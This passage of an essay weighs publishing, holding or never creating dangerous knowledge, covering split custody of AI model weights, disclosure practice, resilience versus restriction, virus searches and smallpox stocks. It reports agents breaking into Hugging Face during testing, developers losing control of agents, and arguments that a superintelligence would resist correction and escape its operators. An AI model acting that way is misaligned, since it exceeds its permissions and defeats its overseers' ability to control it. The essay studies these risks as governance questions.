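An AI model suits divided custody better than a scientific idea does, because nobody can memorise billions of parameters. A developer could encrypt the parameters and split the key among several organisations. This would work well for a model in storage, but a model in use is harder to protect because the computers running it need the parameters in readable form. Some chips can decrypt data inside a protected area that even the computer's owner has difficulty reading, and the custodians could agree to unlock the model only there. They would then all depend on the chip's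 maker, a shared weakness that could make them fail together.

Two organisations could instead each run half of the model and pass partial results to each other. But half a model, unlike one of Shamir's shares, reveals a lot about the whole. A thief might be able to train a replacement for the missing half with far fewer resources than it would take to build a new model from scratch.

A company can divide release decisions without cryptography. It could require four of five custodians to approve a release, and let any one of them pause the model for a few days afterwards. A longer pause would need a majority. Any custodian who saw a danger could then act quickly, but one who was too cautious could not keep a useful model off the market indefinitely.

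AI companies have mostly divided control internally. In May 2025 Anthropic began requiring two people to authorise access to model parameters. In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay a release. Anthropic's rule protects against a rogue employee, and OpenAI's committee can restrain executives, but neither gives control to anyone independent of the company.

Anthropic comes closest to sharing a decision with an outsider in its Specialized Access tier, where it and the US government jointly review new applicants. The joint review covers who may use a model with fewer restrictions, not whether Anthropic releases the model. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could warn the public about a dangerous model, but they could not stop its release without a key or a vote.

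As far as is publicly known, by the end of November 2026 no leading developer had given independent organisations shares of the key to its best model, or a binding vote on releasing it. A company could try this first with a model it has decided not to release. It would lose no sales if the custodians were slow, and the model may be as valuable to a thief as one the company sells.

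## When publishing, or never making it, is better than holding

A holder can be imperfect but must be better than the alternatives. Someone who discovers dangerous knowledge can publish or destroy it instead, and could often have chosen not to look for it.

Suppose outsiders would kill h people each year that they have the hazard before defences are ready. Building defences takes d years if everyone can work on them, or D years if only the holder's chosen defenders can.

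| Option | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Publish | hd |
| Hold | h[D − (1 − e^(−λD))/λ] + A |
| Never make | qhd + L |

Here λ is r + Np, the rate at which rediscovery and leaks end exclusivity. The bracketed term is the average time that outsiders have the hazard before defences are ready. A is the number of deaths from the holder's own accidents and abuse, plus the lives lost because outsiders can't use the knowledge for good. L is the number of lives lost if everyone goes without the knowledge, and q is the chance that somebody else produces and spreads it anyway.

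If h is 1,000, d is one year and D is two years, publishing loses 1,000 lives. Holding loses only 97 lives plus A if λ is 5% a year. But if outsiders would get the hazard after a year on average, holding loses 1,135 lives plus A, which is worse than publishing because secrecy has slowed the defenders down. Leaving A aside, publishing and holding lose the same number of lives when outsiders would take about 15 months on average. If q is 10%, never making the hazard loses 100 lives plus L, so the choice between that and holding at the 5% rate depends almost entirely on A and L.

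These figures assume that outsiders who get the hazard keep quiet about it. If everyone found out and helped to finish the defences, the 1,135 would fall to about 570. Publishing is therefore better only when secrecy slows the defence a lot and attackers are likely to get the hazard unnoticed.

The options also differ in how reversible they are. A holder can publish later, and someone who decides against an experiment can usually run it later, but nobody can take back a publication. This is a reason for caution about publishing when the facts are unclear, especially if the harm would be permanent.

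### Whether publication helps attack or defence

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares what attackers and defenders gain from a publication. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. The gain also depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight helps experts, working code helps less skilled people, and a model's trained parameters help those who can't afford to train one.

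Publication helps defenders if it gets more people working on the problem, a good fix exists, and the fix is easy to distribute. Software flaws often meet all three conditions. The software's maker can usually write a patch within weeks, and many computers install it automatically.

Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He knew of no complete remedy except replacing the whole system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing nuclear engineering is worse still, because a centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but not build a better shelter.

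Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Defenders may also gain little from publication if they are large technology companies, whose own AI researchers would probably have found the insight anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out other benefits of openness, such as faster science and public scrutiny of laboratories, which may outweigh the loss of security.

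In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Holding the model for nine months probably prevented little harm, but it also had few drawbacks.

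Researchers often justify publishing by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to ignore this and ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow. That is good advice if the field might agree on a rule. But if rivals have already decided to publish, one researcher's silence may only keep the knowledge from defenders who don't follow those rivals' work.

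Defenders can patch the software flaws that an AI system finds, but this supports publishing the system only if patches keep up with discoveries. By October 2026, developers had released patches for only about 7% of the flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found with Mythos. If Anthropic had published the model in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while nearly all of them were still unpatched.

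### Telling the maker first

Computer security researchers usually combine holding with publishing. They tell the software's maker about a flaw, give it time to write a patch, and then tell everyone. If a patch takes 60 days and attackers act on the announcement at once, immediate publication leaves users exposed for 60 days. If the researchers tell only the maker, and outsiders rediscover flaws as often as they do in Android, there is about a 4% chance that someone else finds this one before the patch is ready. The average exposure then falls to just over a day.

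Eventually publishing a flaw also matters, because a software maker under no pressure may never patch it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers a 90-day deadline. The US National Security Agency set no deadline for the flaw that its hacking tool EternalBlue exploited, and Microsoft fixed the flaw only after thieves had taken the tool.

Delaying publication works less well when many companies have to cooperate. In June 2017, Google's researchers told chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that affected most modern processors. The companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed programmers making unusual fixes and worked out enough about the flaws to force an announcement six days early.

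For some hazards, there is no manufacturer who can issue a patch. A virologist who finds a dangerous mutation can warn vaccine developers, but they may need years, and for some viruses, such as HIV, nobody has yet made a vaccine that works. OpenAI borrowed the security term "responsible disclosure" for its gradual release of GPT-2, although no manufacturer was writing a patch during the delay. Project Glasswing was much closer to the security practice, because Anthropic's partners used the delay to repair their own software.

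### Resilience or restriction

*AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that society should depend much less on holders. It contrasts nonproliferation, which limits how many people can get a powerful AI capability, with resilience, which means preparing so that attacks and accidents do less damage. To build resilience, a government can require companies to screen DNA orders, for example, or it can help hospitals find weaknesses in their computers. These defences work whether an attacker uses a stolen model, an open-weight model or no AI.

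Narayanan and Kapoor have two main objections to nonproliferation. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would need more and more surveillance. Nonproliferation is also brittle, because if a country's main protection is that few people have a certain model, one theft or one cheaper training method can remove that protection. Concentrating models in a few companies adds other weaknesses. A fault in one model affects every product that relies on it, and only staff at those companies have the deep access that safety research needs.

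The best historical example in Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale that no person could match, and anyone can download one. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers have nevertheless become a core tool for defenders, who can examine their own systems more deeply than attackers can. They admit that earlier changes were painful. Internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could shut down major websites.

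People who favour restriction reply that AI has a physical bottleneck. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare advanced AI chips with uranium. They want states to track the chips, protect the parameters of the best models from theft and make AI companies block malicious users. They aim these measures mainly at terrorists and small rogue states, and expect the great powers to restrain one another by other means.

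Kapoor and Narayanan deny that AI has any bottleneck like enriched uranium, and they estimate that restrictions keep a capability from the public for a few months at most. Chips are a bottleneck for a terrorist group that wants to train its own leading model, but the group may need far fewer of them to run an open-weight model that somebody else has trained. Chip controls therefore protect little once a developer has openly released an equivalent model.

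A few months can still be valuable. If defenders need two years to prepare and restriction gives them a six-month start, the dangerous period falls from 24 months to 18. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and their objections are much stronger against permanent restrictions. They also admit that resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government has a poor record of providing. If the government can't prepare hospitals in time, giving everyone the capability sooner will make things worse.

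In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anderljung and Hazell think the case for restricting a capability is strongest when misuse would do especially serious harm, other remedies would not be enough, and developers can restrict the capability without blocking many good uses, though they don't insist on all three. Where possible, they prefer remedies that come later, such as removing harmful images from social media or prosecuting offenders, because these interfere less with honest users.

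Mythos met all three conditions in April 2026. Successful attacks could have done great damage, most of the flaws had no patch, and Anthropic could give the model to defenders without releasing it to everyone. Voice imitation meets the conditions much less well, because a bank can protect itself by calling the customer back and the technology has many harmless uses. Whether the conditions are met can also change over time, so a holder should check them again whenever a rival releases something similar.

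Despite their slogans, the two sides agree on some restrictions outside AI. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, the longer paper behind the post, also argues for restricting some of the non-AI capabilities that people need to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want controls on dangerous biological materials and equipment.

### What insiders know first

A holder that delays releasing a model usually keeps using it. From February to June 2026, Anthropic's staff and partners could see firsthand what Mythos could do, while the public relied on the company's descriptions. If models keep improving inside companies while the public uses weaker ones, governments get less warning and fewer outsiders can find faults. A wide gap would also make it easier for insiders to seize power.

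Supporters of restriction can answer that a company can tell people what a model does without releasing it. Anthropic's April announcement, for example, warned the public that AI hacking had improved sharply. But critics such as Schneier couldn't test the company's claims, and a company chooses what to announce. The public would be better informed if embedded evaluators could publish what they found.

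A company that considers a model too dangerous to release should also have to explain why it is safe to use internally. During OpenAI's own tests, with no customers involved, its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Superintelligence that nobody could hold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that no holder could control a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, and so can't reliably choose the aims that result. A superintelligence with the wrong aims, they say, would resist correction, and people would fail to stop it. If they are right, a careful builder would lose control just as a reckless one would.

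Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that a careful company could build a very powerful AI and use it only for safe tasks in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of their book's online supplement. People in the industry had suggested using such an AI to persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI, since it would only have to talk. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to persuade almost anyone would need a detailed understanding of people and very general reasoning skills, which it could also use to escape its operators. They compare the plan to training an AI to drive red cars and relying on it being unable to drive blue ones.

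They also consider an AI that only writes mathematical proofs, which a simple program could check. That would be much safer, but they know of no proof that would stop another developer from building a superintelligence. They conclude that an AI powerful enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to use.

This is a good objection to any plan in which one system saves the world in a single step, but it is weaker against a plan with many smaller steps. Mythos is not a superintelligence, but it has helped developers repair thousands of flaws, and similar systems might help researchers control the next generation. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this because they think an AI capable of solving the alignment problem would already need to be aligned. OpenAI's trouble with its agents in 2026 gives them some support, since developers lost control of systems far weaker than a superintelligence,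 although they could still find and stop those systems.

The case for building advanced AI rests on the good it could do, such as curing diseases, and on the fear that somebody worse will build it first. The second reason depends heavily on how likely even a careful company is to cause a disaster. Having it replace a careless rival looks attractive if that chance is only 2%, but if it is 95%, the replacement can reduce the risk by at most five percentage points.

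If only one company refused to build, q would stay high, so Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could restrain one another even without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. This could work without trust between states, but only if they detected a dangerous project in time, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

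### Viruses that nobody should look for

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped found SecureDNA, has argued against searching for animal viruses that could cause pandemics. Nature contains a huge number of viruses, and a terrorist would not know which to choose. Scientists who test them and publish which are the most dangerous give him that information. Thousands of people have the skills to make a virus from its published genome, so a successful search could give each of them a weapon.

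Supporters of the search for dangerous viruses hope to prepare vaccines before a virus reaches people. Esvelt thinks the benefit is small, because nobody can show that such a vaccine protects people until an outbreak begins, and the next pandemic may come from a virus nobody had tested. Even a small risk of misuse can outweigh a real benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that finding a dangerous virus brings a 5% chance of a vaccine that saves a million lives, an expected gain of 50,000 lives. If misuse would kill ten million people, a 0.5% chance of misuse cancels that gain.

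In 2021 the US Agency for International Development began a $125 million programme to find unknown animal viruses. It ended the programme early, in 2023, after critics objected to the risks. Other defences against pandemics, such as cleaner indoor air and better monitoring of outbreaks, don't need a list of dangerous viruses.

Choosing not to look for dangerous knowledge works only if others are unlikely to find it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that dangerous weapons rarely appear by accident and usually come from people who understand a subject and search deliberately. This makes choosing not to search more effective. But he also says that scientists find such puzzles very tempting, and thinks they should resist.

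Nielsen gives an example of how hard it is to hold back part of a dangerous idea. Ted Taylor, an American nuclear weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a very simple way to make a crude bomb but did not want to describe it. After reading the interview, the physicist Peter Zimmerman worked out a design. The difficulty of getting plutonium still protected the world.

People can agree more easily not to make something when it is still far off. In December 2024 Esvelt and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Such bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They were thought to be at least a decade away. Like Szilard with the chain reaction, the scientists had to publicise the danger to persuade others to stay away from it, but they had far more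 time.

### The last smallpox stocks

Smallpox last spread naturally in 1977. The following year Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died after catching the virus at the University of Birmingham in England, where a laboratory was studying it. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and by the mid-1980s only the United States and the Soviet Union kept official stocks, which are now in Atlanta and Siberia.

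In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, set June 1999 as the date for destroying both stocks of smallpox virus. It then postponed the date, and in 2002 it let the two countries keep the virus for research without a new deadline. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that the Assembly ordered a major review in 2007 and in 2011 reaffirmed its earlier decisions, which still called for the virus to be destroyed eventually.

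Those who want to destroy the smallpox stocks say that an accident or theft could bring back a disease that killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. They also have reason to distrust the holders, because the Soviet Union secretly developed smallpox as a weapon while it supported WHO's eradication campaign.

Those who want to keep the stocks say that researchers need live virus to develop better drugs, vaccines and tests in case smallpox returns. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) lists two antiviral drugs approved for smallpox, one in the United States in 2018 and another in Russia in 2022. It also says the research has helped against mpox, a related disease with 124,753 confirmed cases from 2022 to 2024. That benefit is real for vaccines and tests but less clear for drugs, because in two trials that reported results in 2024, tecovirimat, the drug approved in the United States,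 did not heal mpox lesions faster than a placebo.

In July 2014 scientists clearing a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health in Maryland found six forgotten vials labelled as smallpox. The vials dated from the 1950s and had sat unguarded for decades, and at least two contained live virus. The discovery is a reason to distrust holders, but it also weakens the case for destroying the known stocks, since other forgotten or hidden vials could survive.

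Synthetic biology weakens that case further. Scientists published the smallpox genome in the 1990s, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported building a related virus, horsepox, from purchased DNA. WHO's advisers noted in 2021 that one country's scientists had reconstructed the Covid-19 virus from its genome before that country reported its first case. Destroying the two stocks would reduce A to zero for smallpox, but q would stay above zero.

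WHO's advisers on variola virus, which causes smallpox, have agreed that the virus should stay in secure storage for research. The World Health Assembly endorsed this in 2024 and plans another review by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The committee also wants developers of rapid tests to use as little live virus as possible. The case for keeping the stocks will weaken as researchers finish the work that requires live virus.

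The arrangement has meanwhile lost part of its basis. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced on 22 January that the United States had left WHO, which oversees both stocks. Members of the U.S. Senate warned in a letter that leaving increased the risk to Americans. WHO nevertheless inspected the Atlanta laboratory that spring and found nothing that needed immediate correction. That result is reassuring, but future inspections will depend on whether the United States, now outside WHO, keeps letting WHO inspectors in.

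### Conditions that favour each option

Most hazards won't fit the same column of the table in every row. For those, the size and permanence of the possible harm should usually count most.

| | Publish | Hold | Never make, or destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | Attackers have it or will soon | Slow enough for defenders to prepare | Unlikely unless somebody goes looking |
| Defences | Quick to build and spread, and faster with more people | Possible, and a chosen group can build them | None likely in time |
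| Harm | Limited or repairable | Serious, but the holder can limit it | Permanent or too large to risk |
| Holder | Likely to abuse or neglect the hazard | Secure, restrained and open to checks | Nobody can control the hazard |
| Benefits | Depend on wide use | Available through controlled access | Small, or available in a safer way |
| Example | A software flaw whose maker ignores the deadline | A new AI hacking ability in its first months | An animal virus that could cause a pandemic |
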